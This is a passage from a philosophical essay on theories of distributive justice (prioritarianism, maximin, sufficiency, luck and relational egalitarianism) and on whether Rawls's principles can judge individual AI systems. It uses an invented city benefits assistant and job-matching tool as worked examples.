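W has the largest total, Y has the highest minimum and Z is the only equal design. With a threshold of 15, both X and Y are sufficient, and a city that breaks the tie by the total would choose X (94 against 69). The prioritarian sum is highest for W if f is the square root and for X if f is −1/x, so two people who both give priority to the worse off can choose different designs.

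Economists often take f from a family associated with Anthony Atkinson, f(x) = x^(1 − p)/(1 − p), with the logarithm of x when p = 1. A small benefit to someone at 10 then counts 2^p times as much as the same benefit to someone at 20. This ratio is about 1.4 for the square root (p = 1/2) and 4 for −1/x (p = 2). In this example, W ranks first until the ratio reaches about 3, then X until about 23, and then Y. When p = 0, the rule is the simple total. As *Eigenism* (2026), a proposed ethics for people and AI systems, points out, the rule approaches maximin as p grows without limit.

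Sufficiency is just as sensitive to the threshold. At 12, all four designs pass. At 17, only Y does, and at 19 none does.

Researchers sometimes choose a rule because it is easy to work with. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a study of how to allocate resources with algorithms that protect people's data, uses the total, partly because researchers already know a lot about protecting privacy when they add up data. The paper acknowledges that this rule treats a population where half have 1 and half have 0 as no worse than one where everyone has 0.5. Ease of use is a reasonable basis for choosing a rule at the start of a technical project, but it gives a city no reason to prefer W.

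### Levelling down

All three groups are worse off under Z than under Y, by 4, 7 and 16 units, but a city that cared only about equality would still have to choose Z.

Hardly anyone cares only about equality. Parfit criticizes a more moderate view, which he calls telic egalitarianism. Its supporters think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, but they also think it is good for people to be better off. They can therefore oppose, overall, a change that makes people equal by harming some and helping nobody. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that they must still consider such a change better in one way, because it removes inequality. They would have to say the same about blinding everyone who can see, even if it did nothing for the blind, which many people find absurd.

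Egalitarians can reply that equality rarely decides such cases. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at 100, half at 100 and half at 200, and half at 70 and half at 200. A moderate egalitarian can prefer the second outcome to the first, because it benefits half the people and harms nobody, but rank the third below the first, even though the third has a larger total. Parfit (2012) later argued that this moderate view doesn't escape the objection, because a theory can reach the right overall verdicts and still be mistaken about what makes outcomes better or worse.

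Larry Temkin, who defends egalitarianism in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, rejects the assumption that an outcome can't be worse in any way unless it is worse for someone. He asks whether it would be bad if the worst mass murderers fared better than the kindest saints, and many people think it would, even if no one were worse off because of it. Parfit did not believe in retribution, but he accepted that the comparison weakens the assumption. He concluded that the Levelling Down Objection has great force but isn't decisive.

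Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by giving up the idea that inequality is bad in itself. Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, think people should sometimes aim for equality for another reason, such as avoiding favouritism. They can say that someone with less has a claim to be raised up but no claim to have others brought down. However, this view weakens the case against inequalities that nobody intended. Parfit imagines that we are about to give people equal shares when a gust of wind scatters the goods unevenly. If our only reason for equal shares was to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to collect the goods and start again, because the scattering involved no favouritism. The company that built the assistant might defend the slow queue in a similar way, since nobody decided that poor readers should wait. But the queue, unlike the scattering, results from a design that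 the city chose and can change.

Levelling down also happens in practice. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to reduce differences in how often its system showed housing advertisements to people of different races and sexes. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, applying Meta's new system to one advertisement in each pair. The system reduced the differences, but the advertisements it was applied to reached 9.8% fewer people on average. Six of the pairs advertised a hair product that the researchers expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four of these, both groups they compared saw less of the advertisement.

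Six small campaigns can't establish how often this happens across Meta, but they show that a company can meet the settlement's targets this way, because the targets limit differences between groups without requiring the company to maintain total reach. Levelling down was also avoidable, because when the researchers divided an advertiser's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also found that constraints meant to make a system fairer can leave some groups much worse off.

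### How much priority for the worst-off?

Someone who accepts the Levelling Down Objection can still care most about the people at the bottom. Parfit calls this the Priority View, now usually known as prioritarianism. He compares being badly off to being at high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if no one were lower down. In the same way, a benefit to someone at 10 matters a lot because 10 is a bad position, whether or not anyone else is at 40. A prioritarian therefore sees nothing good in Z that Y lacks, and has the same reason to help people abroad as people nearby.

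Prioritarians have to decide how much priority to give the worse off. Parfit imagines two populations that have never heard of each other, one at 100 and the other at 200, and asks whether it would be better if both were at 140. He suggests that a prioritarian can say yes, although the total would fall from 300 to 280. The answer depends on the weights. The equal outcome is better if a level x has the value −1/x, but the unequal one is better, by 24.1 to 23.7, if the value is the square root of x. Parfit admitted that the view contains no formula for the weights and that people must use their judgment.

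They also have to decide whether the worse off are the people with the worse lives overall, those who are worse off now, or those with the more urgent needs. Parfit imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that sometimes affects the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the same number of poor people, when everyone involved would rather have the holiday. Someone who would treat the illness first is giving priority to urgent needs rather than to people with worse lives. The city faces a similar choice when one claimant had a comfortable life until last month but can't pay her rent, and another has been poor all her life but has a rent-free room at her sister's. Most benefits offices would help the first claimant sooner, which is hard to justify if priority depends on whole lives.

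Another problem with a prioritarian sum is that enough small gains can outweigh a terrible loss. Suppose a change to the assistant lowers one claimant from 10 to 5 and raises others from 40 to 50. With −1/x, the loss is 1/5 − 1/10 = 0.1 and each gain is 1/40 − 1/50 = 0.005, so the change counts as an improvement if at least 21 people gain. A larger p would require more people to gain, but some number would always be enough.

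Maximin doesn't allow this, because no gain to the better off can make up for a loss to the worst-off. But it also ignores large losses to people just above the bottom. For example, moving from X to Y gives the worst-off group 2 units but takes 7 from the middle group and 20 from the top group. If W and Z were the only designs available, maximin would require Z, which gives the bottom group 2 more units but takes 92 from the others in total. It would require Z even if the bottom group gained only a hundredth of a unit.

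Parfit regards Rawls's difference principle as an extreme form of priority for the worse off, applied to a representative member of the worst-off group rather than to the worst-off individual. Rawls's restrictions on the principle make choices like the one between W and Z less common, but they don't explain why 2 units should outweigh 92.

Rawls was also inconsistent about ties. Parfit found three answers in *A Theory of Justice* to whether it is better for two people to be at the same level or for one to be at that level and the other higher. Rawls preferred the equal outcome in one passage, treated the two as equally good in his diagram, and implied elsewhere that the unequal one was better. Parfit thought the last was Rawls's real view, because people behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be the better-off person and would have no reason to refuse the extra benefit. If so, Rawls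 should accept leximin. A version of Y with scores of 18, 21 and 60 would then be better than Y, although the worst-off group gains nothing.

### Having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it is wrong for people not to have enough, but not wrong for some to have less than others. He called this the doctrine of sufficiency. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) traces later formal work on sufficiency mainly to Frankfurt and explains that he wanted basic principles to rest on absolute judgments rather than comparisons between people. In his best-known example, ten people each need five units of something to survive, and only forty units exist. Everyone would die if the units were shared equally, but eight people could live if the other two got nothing.

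The example shows that equality can be disastrous when there isn't enough for everyone, but it doesn't show that sufficiency is the right rule. Someone who wanted to save as many lives as possible would also give five units to eight people, and so would egalitarians who care about anything besides equality. The argument therefore mainly defeats strict equality.

*How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises the most influential criticism, by the philosopher Paula Casal. She separates a positive thesis, that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, from a negative thesis, that certain further distributive requirements don't matter. The positive thesis is easy to accept, but the negative one implies that if everyone is above 15 and the city has money left over, it has no reason of justice to spend it on the group at 16 rather than the group at 50. Casal concluded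 that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them.

Deveaux (2017) also thinks Frankfurt's claim about "the moral innocence of economic inequality" is worth revisiting in light of research on the harm inequality does. One response is that Frankfurt's claim concerns inequality itself, so he can still object to its effects. This response protects his principle but concedes much of the practical argument, because a government may then have to reduce inequality even after everyone has enough.

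Thresholds also create a problem for people below them. Frankfurt held that when not everyone can have enough, as many people as possible should. If the threshold is 15, a rule based only on how many people reach it would favour raising one claimant from 14 to 15 over raising another from 2 to 14, because only the first would have enough. The worst-off people would therefore come last. To avoid this, a sufficientarian can also consider how far each person falls short and give larger shortfalls more weight. The rule then becomes a form of prioritarianism below the threshold.

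The opposite danger is that nothing remains for anyone above the threshold. Some people will always fall below it because of rare diseases or accidents that are hard to prevent. If any gain below the threshold outweighs every gain above it, a society would have to spend all its spare money on harder and harder cases. The city might have to cancel an improvement that would save nine thousand people an hour each because one unusual claim still takes a day too long. A lower threshold would make this happen less often but protect fewer people. I think a strict threshold is most convincing for a short list of serious harms, such as losing a home, where few people would object to the spending.

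### Nozick's objection to patterns

All five rules rank outcomes by their scores. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a distribution should instead be judged by how people came to have what they have. In his view, people are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received through voluntary exchanges or gifts from others who were entitled to it, and past injustices should be corrected. According to Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, he rejected the term "distributive justice" because he thought it implied that people could redistribute goods without regard to how they were produced.

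Nozick's most famous example starts with whichever distribution the reader thinks best. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The new distribution no longer fits the original pattern, but the fans paid willingly, so Nozick asked how it could be unjust. This example is the basis for his complaint about constant interference, which Rawls tried to answer with tax rules that people know in advance.

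From this point of view, the scores of W, X, Y and Z don't determine which is just. Nozick would ask where the city's money came from, and he opposed taxing some people to support others. A private company that sold an assistant with scores like W's would do nothing unjust if its customers agreed to the terms and it had acquired its resources fairly.

Parfit answers with a case in which goods fall from the sky, as manna does in the Bible, and more fall on some people than on others. Goods don't belong to someone just because they landed on her. She might say that she has staked a claim to them or added her labour. Such claims can matter under existing institutions, but philosophers who study distribution are asking what those institutions should be. Parfit thought that claims to own what one happens to receive looked weakest for windfalls, and that someone who rejects them there will find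 them harder to defend when inequality comes from fertile soil or inborn talent.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, partly because inventors draw on knowledge that others have built up over centuries. Nozick denied that people who passively receive a public good have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers don't receive this knowledge passively, since they use it on an industrial scale to train their systems and profit from the result.

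This is a good reason to think developers owe something, but not to favor any particular rule for sharing it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people may disagree about how much is due and whether everyone should receive the same amount. Under W, the three groups gain 2, 10 and 50 units compared with the old office, so everyone benefits even though the top group receives 81% of the total gain.

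### Luck and choice

Luck egalitarians think it matters why someone is badly off, which none of the rules so far takes into account. As *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (2026) explains, they want to remove or compensate for inequalities that come from brute luck, such as being born disabled or into a poor family, and to allow those that come from responsible choices. Dworkin's theory of equal resources, which uses the insurance test described earlier, is a leading example.

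Parfit notes that many people accept that no one deserves a larger share of windfalls, and that they may then come to see fertile land, and after that inborn talent, as a similar kind of luck. If people with the same talents end up unequal because some work harder, the difference lies partly in their ability to make an effort, which may be another talent, and partly in their decision to try. Most egalitarians accept inequalities that come from choice, but some object even to these, since a person might be unlucky in not enjoying work. Parfit adds that showing an advantage to be undeserved isn't enough to justify equal shares. It means the better off have no principled objection to redistribution, but a utilitarian would agree with that and redistribute to produce the largest total benefit instead.

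Gabriel and Kasirzadeh show what this view can add to sufficiency. They note that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. A claim to technology based on human rights is "capped" because it ends once people's basic needs are met, whereas a claim based on the luck of birthplace lasts as long as people's prospects differ for reasons they didn't choose.

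The distinction between luck and choice is hard to apply in a benefits office. Suppose one claimant waits ten weeks because she never had the chance to learn to read well, while another turned down a free course on using the app. A luck egalitarian would give the first a stronger claim to help. The city would then have to find out whether the second turned down the course because she was lazy, ill or looking after someone, and the assistant might have to ask her. A claimant whose nephew reads her letters to her is also lucky, so strict luck egalitarians might have to support compensating people without such help.

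People and AI systems may also differ over how much responsibility should matter. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and language models chose which of two patients should get a kidney, or left the decision to chance. Both held patients responsible for illnesses linked to unhealthy behaviour. People tended to let this affect who got the kidney, whereas most models refused and called it unfair, and the more capable models refused more consistently. Llama-4-Scout was an exception. It almost always chose the same patient and never left the decision to chance, while people left it to chance about a third of the time. A hospital that let a model decide could therefore have a different policy on responsibility from the one its patients expect, though their expecting a policy doesn't show that it is right.

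### Standing as equals

Elizabeth Anderson, who later defended capabilities as a metric, argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that luck egalitarianism is too harsh to the imprudent and disrespectful to the unlucky. In one of her examples, a careless driver causes a crash, and the ambulance crew leaves him to die because he chose not to buy insurance. The unlucky do get help, she argued, but only because the state has judged them inferior in talent or health. She thought a theory of equality should at least express equal respect and concern for everyone, and that luck egalitarianism does not.

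Elizabeth Anderson thought the purpose of equality was to end oppression, not to cancel out luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes distributive egalitarians, who want people to have equal shares of some good, from relational egalitarians, who want communities without hierarchy, exploitation or marginalisation. Anderson is a relational egalitarian and calls her view democratic equality. The Diversity Reading List's *Anderson, Elizabeth. What is the Point of Equality?* describes it as a version of the capability approach, under which people are entitled to whatever they need to escape oppressive relationships and to take part as equal citizens in a democracy.

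This is a sufficiency rule in form, and inequalities above the threshold are not unjust in themselves. But the threshold depends partly on what others have. If 15 is enough to take part as an equal when the top group is at 50, it may not be enough when the top group is at 90 and can pay for lobbyists and newspapers. Anderson can therefore object to a large gap without saying that inequality is bad in itself. She also avoids the Levelling Down Objection, because she has no reason to prefer Z to Y if nobody has power over anyone else.

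Democratic equality would also lead the city to look at how the assistant treats people. Someone who refused a free course still needs to claim her benefits, so she doesn't lose that entitlement because of her earlier choice. The city shouldn't make claimants plead for a faster decision by listing their failings. But Anderson doesn't give an exact measure of when people stand as equals, and a score can't be used as one. Two councillors could agree on everything in the table and still disagree about whether a claimant with a score of 16 can deal with an official as an equal.

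### Matching rules to metrics

Some rules can't be combined with some metrics because the metric doesn't provide the information the rule requires. Adding up benefits requires a common unit. A prioritarian sum also requires a scale that shows how badly off each person is, while maximin only requires identifying the worst position under each design and comparing those positions. Sufficiency requires only a yes or no on whether each person reaches the threshold. The three groups' scores assume that someone has already combined health, dignity, literacy and everything else into one number. Sen doubted that people would agree on exact weights, and Nussbaum denied that the central capabilities have a common unit.

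Sufficiency therefore suits Nussbaum's theory, because a city can check each capability separately. If 15 were the threshold, her theory would exclude W and Z but give no reason to choose between X and Y, because it has no rule for comparing outcomes above the threshold. Sen commits to no single rule, but his preference for partial agreement is useful here. Every rule in the table except strict equality ranks X above the old office and Y above Z. A council could abandon the old office and rule out Z without first agreeing on a theory of justice.

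Strict equality suits some goods much better than others. Few people would support giving the middle group two votes each on the grounds that it harms nobody's health or income. An extra vote for one person makes everyone else's count for less, so taking it away helps the others. Faster decisions can have the same effect. If the city has a hundred cheap flats and gives them to the first hundred people it approves, faster decisions for the top group push slower claimants down the list. Slowing the top group to the same pace would then benefit those claimants, so the Levelling Down Objection wouldn't apply.

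Mixed rules are often more plausible than pure ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that an AI system should not maximise utility without limit where fundamental rights are at issue, and that giving everyone the same interface isn't enough in welfare or education. This amounts to maximising the total within limits. If the city required every group to reach a minimum of 15, or any other minimum above 12 and up to 16, and then maximised the total, it would choose X. A prioritarian sum with square roots would also favour X among the designs that meet the minimum. If the city instead required that no group do worse than under the old office, it would exclude Y and Z, and W would have the largest remaining total.

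A strict minimum can give strange results near the threshold. If W's bottom group scored 14.9 instead of 12, it would miss the threshold by only a tenth of a unit, but the city would still have to choose X and give up about 41 units in total. The city could instead treat each shortfall as a serious loss that a very large gain elsewhere might outweigh. I think this rule is better for waiting times, where a day more or less makes little difference. A strict minimum is better for the ability to make a claim at all, because a city that could trade that ability for other gains could always save money by shutting out a few people.

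## Can principles written for a whole society judge a single AI system?

The comparison of four designs treated the benefits assistant as if nothing else affected its claimants' lives. But Rawls described the difference principle as a macro principle, meant for a society's major institutions taken together. His book *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, and the people choosing principles behind the veil of ignorance don't know how advanced their society's technology is. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel 2022) argues that Rawls's principles still apply to some AI systems.

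### How AI enters the basic structure

Gabriel starts from the claim that the basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology together produce stable ways of doing things. A benefits system includes laws, officials, forms, databases and telephones. When the invented city replaces its counter with an app, the law stays the same, but the practice changes because different people now find it easy to claim benefits.

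AI already shapes many such practices. Courts use software to help decide who gets bail or parole, and welfare agencies and lenders use it to decide whom to help or refuse. The software's predictions can change the outcomes they predict. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who observed that a lender who labels a borrower risky charges her more and so makes her more likely to default, whereas an engineer who studies a bridge does not change the bridge.

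Rawls gave two grounds for bringing an institution under his principles, and Gabriel argues that these AI systems now meet both. One is that society needs the institution to maintain background justice, which keeps many separate transactions from adding up to an unfair result. Credit scores and insurance prices use people's past choices to set their future options, so they can widen small early differences. The other is that the institution profoundly affects people's life prospects. Both grounds apply to an algorithm that, Baumann reports, Austria's public employment service used to score jobseekers' chances of finding work. It systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes.

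Gabriel concludes that when AI becomes part of a major institution, the principles that govern the institution also govern the AI. A system could satisfy those principles either by meeting each one itself or by fitting into a society that meets them overall. Gabriel often writes as if each system must meet every principle itself, and most of the later disagreement is about whether that makes sense.

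### What the principles would ask of a system

Publicity would require the city to justify the assistant with reasons all citizens could accept, and the supplier's convenience would not be enough. Gabriel infers that developers have a duty to test such systems before releasing them and to explain in plain language how they perform, since people can't debate a system they know nothing about.

The liberty principle rules out some discrimination directly. Gabriel cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who argued that the principle forbids officials to apply an institution's rules unevenly because of racial prejudice. Gabriel sees no reason to excuse software that inherits the same bias. Rawls allowed the list of basic liberties to vary with a society's technology, and Gabriel suggests that a right to privacy may now belong on that list, to protect people from invasive surveillance and manipulation.

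Fair equality of opportunity requires more than a tool that ignores race and class. If rich children attend better schools, a hiring tool based only on qualifications will still favour them. Gabriel thinks AI systems in important roles should help to correct such disadvantages. He admits that this may conflict with the liberty principle, because treating each applicant consistently can produce very different results for different groups.

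His strictest test, the difference principle, has two levels. A technology fails if it makes the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms, however efficient it is. If it passes, it must also make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design would. Suppose the thousand slow claimants are the least advantaged people in the city. The assistant fails at the first level because their wait rises from four weeks to ten. Even if the city brought the wait back down to four weeks, the assistant would fail at the second level if a part-time counter could give them a decision in two.

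This test leaves two things unclear. The first is how expensive an alternative can be and still count. A personal caseworker for every slow claimant would serve them better than a counter, but the money might otherwise pay for schools or clinics that the same people use, and nobody can settle that trade-off by examining the assistant. The second is whose position matters, because Gabriel moves between the least advantaged member of "that system" and the least advantaged member of society, who may be different people. The worst-served mortgage applicant is probably much richer than someone who could never apply for one, so a mortgage tool could do everything possible for its worst-off users and nothing for the worst-off citizens.

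Gabriel also rejects the idea that companies may build whatever sells as long as governments later tax the winners and compensate the losers. Designers can prevent inequality in ways that are no longer possible once a system is in use, and money can't repair every loss. A government can send a cheque to someone whom a hiring tool has rejected fifty times, but the cheque won't restore her confidence that employers see her as an equal. This is a strong argument for thinking about justice at the design stage, but it doesn't show that each design must pass the difference principle on its own.

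He is more cautious about applying the principles to systems outside major institutions, such as search engines and video recommendations. These systems probably have profound effects because they influence what people believe and want. But he finds it less clear that society needs them to maintain background justice, and he calls the case inconclusive. Rawls, however, held that justice also restricts activities outside the basic structure. For example, Rawls didn't count the media as part of that structure, but he thought a just society must organise them so that citizens keep a fair chance of political influence. By the same reasoning, a video app must not undermine fair elections, even though it need not benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

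### From a principle to a constraint

Machine-learning researchers have taken a more direct route, expressing a principle as a formula and requiring the system to satisfy it. So many of them have turned to Rawls that he has been called "artificial intelligence's favorite philosopher", a description Lundgard (2020) repeats in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*.

Baumann describes the usual set-up, in which a system makes a yes-or-no decision D about each person, such as whether to offer a loan. The right decision depends on an outcome Y that nobody knows yet, such as whether the person would repay. The system predicts Y from data about the person, and D is yes if the prediction is above a cut-off.

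To apply a theory of justice, researchers also need to say how much the decision benefits the person. Call this u(D, Y). A loan might be worth 1 to someone who repays it and −1 to someone who defaults and loses her savings, while a refusal counts as 0. For any decision rule r, the benefit to a group a is then:

Bₐ(r) = the average of u(D, Y) over everyone in group a

Different ideas of justice place different demands on these averages:

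- Equality requires Bₐ(r) to be the same for every group.
- A minimum threshold requires Bₐ(r) ≥ s for every group, where s is the least that any group should receive. The developer can then choose whichever remaining rule does best on some other goal, such as profit or total benefit.
- Maximin requires the rule with the largest minₐ Bₐ(r), the benefit to the group that does worst.

The threshold constraint becomes maximin if a developer raises the threshold s to the highest level that any rule can achieve for every group.

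Suppose a job-matching tool serves two groups of the same size and could use one of three rules. The benefit to each group is the share of its members who find work.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Q | 60% | 65% | 62.5% |
| R | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Equality selects R, although both groups do better under Q. Maximin selects Q. A threshold of 50% allows all three, so a developer who wanted the highest average would choose P. A threshold of 60% allows only Q, and no rule can meet a higher threshold.

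*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles in computer science, describes several systems that use maximin or its counterpart, minimax, which minimizes the largest error or cost. Under these methods, fairness depends on the outcome for the worst-off group, not on the gap between groups. The survey also reports Derek Leben's proposal to use maximin to choose among fairness measures. A designer would model the distribution that each measure produces and pick the measure whose distribution has the highest minimum.

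A constraint of this kind is precise, and a city could check whether a supplier had met it, but someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit. Lundgard points out that researchers often use "fairness metric" to mean both a metric and a distributive rule. "Equal predictive accuracy", for example, combines accuracy with equality. Accuracy isn't one of Rawls's primary goods. A tool could be equally accurate for rich and poor applicants, and an employer could still use its predictions to hire only the rich.

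Researchers also have to decide who the worst-off are. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) applies the difference principle to search engines and similar systems by looking at the person they serve worst. Plain maximin ignores gains to everyone else, so the paper recommends leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls wanted to give priority to the total or average benefit of a group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals. A user who gets bad results from one search engine may not belong to that group.

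### Two tools for the same people

Suppose the city also buys a job-matching tool, and groups A and B use both it and the benefits assistant. Each tool has two possible settings. The benefits assistant can give the groups gains of (2, 2) or (1, 6), with A's gain listed first. The job-matching tool can give them (2, 2) or (6, 1). All gains are in the same unit, and the groups start out equally well off.

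| Benefits assistant | Job-matching tool | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 6) | (2, 2) | 3 | 8 |
| (2, 2) | (6, 1) | 8 | 3 |
| (1, 6) | (6, 1) | 7 | 7 |

If the two developers each applied maximin to their own tool, both would choose (2, 2), because its minimum is 2 and the other setting's is 1. Each group would then gain 4 in total. If both chose the other setting, each group would gain 7, so applying maximin to the whole city requires the settings that it rules out for each tool separately.

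Franke (2024) named this problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*. A rule has the aggregation property if following it in every part guarantees that the whole follows it too. The difference principle lacks this property. Philosophers had noticed a similar problem outside AI. Paseau and Saunders (2015) showed in *Fairness and Aggregation* that two distributions can each be fair in isolation but unfair together, and that two unfair ones can be fair together.

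The problem would remain even if each developer cared about the groups' totals and not only about its own tool. If the job-matching tool is set to (2, 2), switching the assistant to (1, 6) lowers the smaller total from 4 to 3, so the assistant's developer won't switch. The other developer will reason the same way. They can reach (7, 7) only by switching together, which requires someone with authority over both, such as the city council. This supports Rawls's decision to start with the basic structure.

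The groups' starting positions also matter. If A starts with 10 and B with 20, the best pair of settings for the worse-off group is (2, 2) for the assistant and (6, 1) for the job-matching tool, which leaves A with 18 and B with 23. Applying maximin to the job-matching tool alone would rule out (6, 1) and leave A with 14 and B with 24, so the poorer group would have 4 units fewer and the richer group only 1 more.

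When there are many tools, the argument against applying maximin within each one doesn't require the losses to balance exactly, as they do in this example. Suppose the city had twenty tools, and each could either give both groups 2 or give 6 to one group and 1 to the other, with chance deciding which group did better. The equal settings, which maximin would choose for each tool, would give each group 40 in total. The unequal settings would give each group 70 on average, and the chance of either group ending up below 40 would be about 1 in 390.

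The defender's better reply is that real disadvantages don't fall at random. Someone with a poor credit record may also have trouble with landlords and insurers. Baumann's examples include the Austrian scoring system and a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud that wrongly accused many families, disproportionately poor or from minorities. If A lost every time, it would end up with 20 instead of 40, and maximin inside each tool would have protected it. Where the same people keep losing and nobody coordinates the systems, maximin inside each tool is a reasonable precaution, though it may give up large gains for everyone.

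Adding up the gains also assumes that one gain can make up for the lack of another. Members of A who are too ill to work get nothing from the job-matching tool, so for them the (7, 7) outcome means a gain of 1 instead of 2. Under Rawls's ranking, if the assistant stopped some people from voting, no number of job offers would make up for it. Developers can apply the liberty principle to a single system much more confidently than the difference principle, because a violation of liberty in one place is wrong whatever happens elsewhere.

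*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, agrees that local maximin can't guarantee a fair society and suggests that taxing billionaires or paying everyone a basic income may do more. This may well be true of income, but it doesn't address Gabriel's point about harms that money can't repair. A city choosing between two designs also still has to choose one.

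### Who should apply the principles?

Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, criticises the researchers who took minimax fairness from Rawls, including Flavia Barsotti and Rüya Gökhan Koçer, whose paper presented Rawls's theory as the foundation for solving bias by gender, ethnicity or disability. Silva objects that it is "too big a jump" from principles for a society's constitution to constraints on a machine-learning system's outputs. The difference principle also compares income groups, so a developer who applies it to men and women has changed it.

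Silva is right about the difference principle, apart from the exception Rawls made for societies that assign unequal rights or opportunities by race or sex. But Silva also argues that Rawls's theory can't deal with racist or sexist decisions at all. On Silva's reading, Rawls condemns a society only for falling short of his two principles, and would permit a particular injustice to continue if removing it made a just society harder to reach. This reading overlooks the liberty principle. If a parole system treats black prisoners more harshly than white prisoners with the same record, it violates equal treatment under the law, and a Rawlsian can object to it without first assessing the whole economy.

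Silva also cites Morten Bay's warning against oversimplifying Rawls or taking his ideas out of context. One example is a proposal to let an AI agent write a society's social contract because it has no personal interests to put aside. For Rawls, the terms of cooperation must come from the people who will live under them, so an impartial outsider can't agree on their behalf, however good its terms are.

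An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) suggests that predicting what people will do may fail to treat them as free. Rawls's theory doesn't bar public institutions from using long-range forecasts of human behaviour. He denied probabilities to the parties behind the veil of ignorance only for the choice of principles. Legislators know the facts about their society, and they can't tell which tax system would most benefit the poor without predicting how people will respond to it. The essay's objection is stronger when an official uses a forecast to decide what one person may do, especially if she can't challenge it.

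*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) takes a position between Gabriel's and Silva's. It accepts that Rawls's principles aren't meant to govern every algorithmic decision, but argues that they should also apply on a smaller scale because companies are part of society and affect its structure. A company's influence does show that justice applies to what it does but, as the two tools illustrate, it doesn't show that the company should apply the difference principle among its own customers.

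Legal philosophers have a similar dispute about private law. Samuel Freeman argues that the difference principle should help determine the rules of contract and property. Lawmakers would choose these rules for their combined effect, and people would then make their own agreements under them, so each contract wouldn't have to favour the poorer party. A government could similarly choose the rules for AI procurement, testing and appeals that work best for the least advantaged, without applying the principle to each product separately.

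Engineers would still have responsibilities. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that predictions are subject to their own kind of justice, distinct from that of the decisions people base on them. They reject both the view that people should build just societies instead of just algorithms and the view that engineers should look only at a model's performance and leave its social harms to policy-makers. If the assistant misreads documents from one country far more often than documents from others, a developer should fix this no matter how fair the city's tax system is.

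Westerstrand applies Rawls's principles to the public and private organisations that develop and use AI, and to the policy-makers who regulate them, which avoids treating the software as the subject of justice. The resulting guidelines keep Rawls's order of priority. Organisations must first avoid threatening anyone's basic liberties, then protect people's opportunities, and then ensure that any inequalities their systems affect bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This order helps when guidelines conflict. For example, mass surveillance that threatened freedom of thought would be wrong even if it benefited the poorest. But the order doesn't settle conflicts between liberties, such as when the same surveillance would prevent violent attacks.

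Westerstrand's example of the last guideline is a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Even if the bank has respected everyone's liberties and corrected the system's biases, the system fails if its main effect is to enrich shareholders. Judging this requires knowing what happens to the profits. If the government taxes them heavily and spends the money on the poor, the system may be part of an arrangement that benefits the least advantaged more than any other. Westerstrand admits that it may be impossible to estimate such effects precisely, and that even identifying the least advantaged is hard. The proposal that companies should release no system that fails the difference principle therefore has the same aggregation problem.

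The guidelines on recruitment are clearer but raise a problem about what to compare AI with. An employer must correct biases in the data, explain each result and prevent the system from amplifying bias, or else not use AI. Westerstrand thinks these conditions are close to impossible to meet with current data, and denies that the bias of human recruiters justifies a lower standard. But if an imperfect tool gave applicants from poor families a better chance than human recruiters do, banning it would leave those applicants with the worse chance. A regulator could allow the tool for a limited time while requiring both the tool and the recruiters to improve.

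### What a fair distribution can miss

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) thought that theories of justice focused too much on who has what. Silva explains Young's alternative with an exercise by Jane Elliott, an American teacher who divided her class by eye colour after the murder of Martin Luther King in 1968. Elliott told the children that blue-eyed people were better and gave the blue-eyed children extra time to play. Silva imagines that Elliott also moved the brown-eyed children to the back, and that after some weeks she no longer noticed when a clever girl there raised her hand. Giving the girl as much playtime as the blue-eyed children wouldn't change this. Young called such patterns structural because people maintain them through habits and unspoken rules that they may not be aware of.

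Silva argues that people find these patterns by talking to one another. A prisoner who is refused parole may think he was unlucky, but prisoners' families who compare experiences may discover that the software rejects people from their neighbourhood much more often. Women who compared experiences at work coined the term "sexual harassment" for behaviour that others had dismissed as flirting. These discussions can reveal problems that developers never thought to measure, though developers would still need data to find out how common a problem is and whether the software causes it.

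An AI system can also change the relationship between citizens and the state, the focus of *More than the Sum of its Parts* (Lopez 2024). Gabriel cites Virginia Eubanks's finding that American agencies collect more data about poor people when they claim benefits and then use it to single them out for further suspicion. Suppose the city's assistant asked claimants from one district to prove their identity three times. If everyone still got the right payment within a week, a record of money and waiting times would show nothing wrong.

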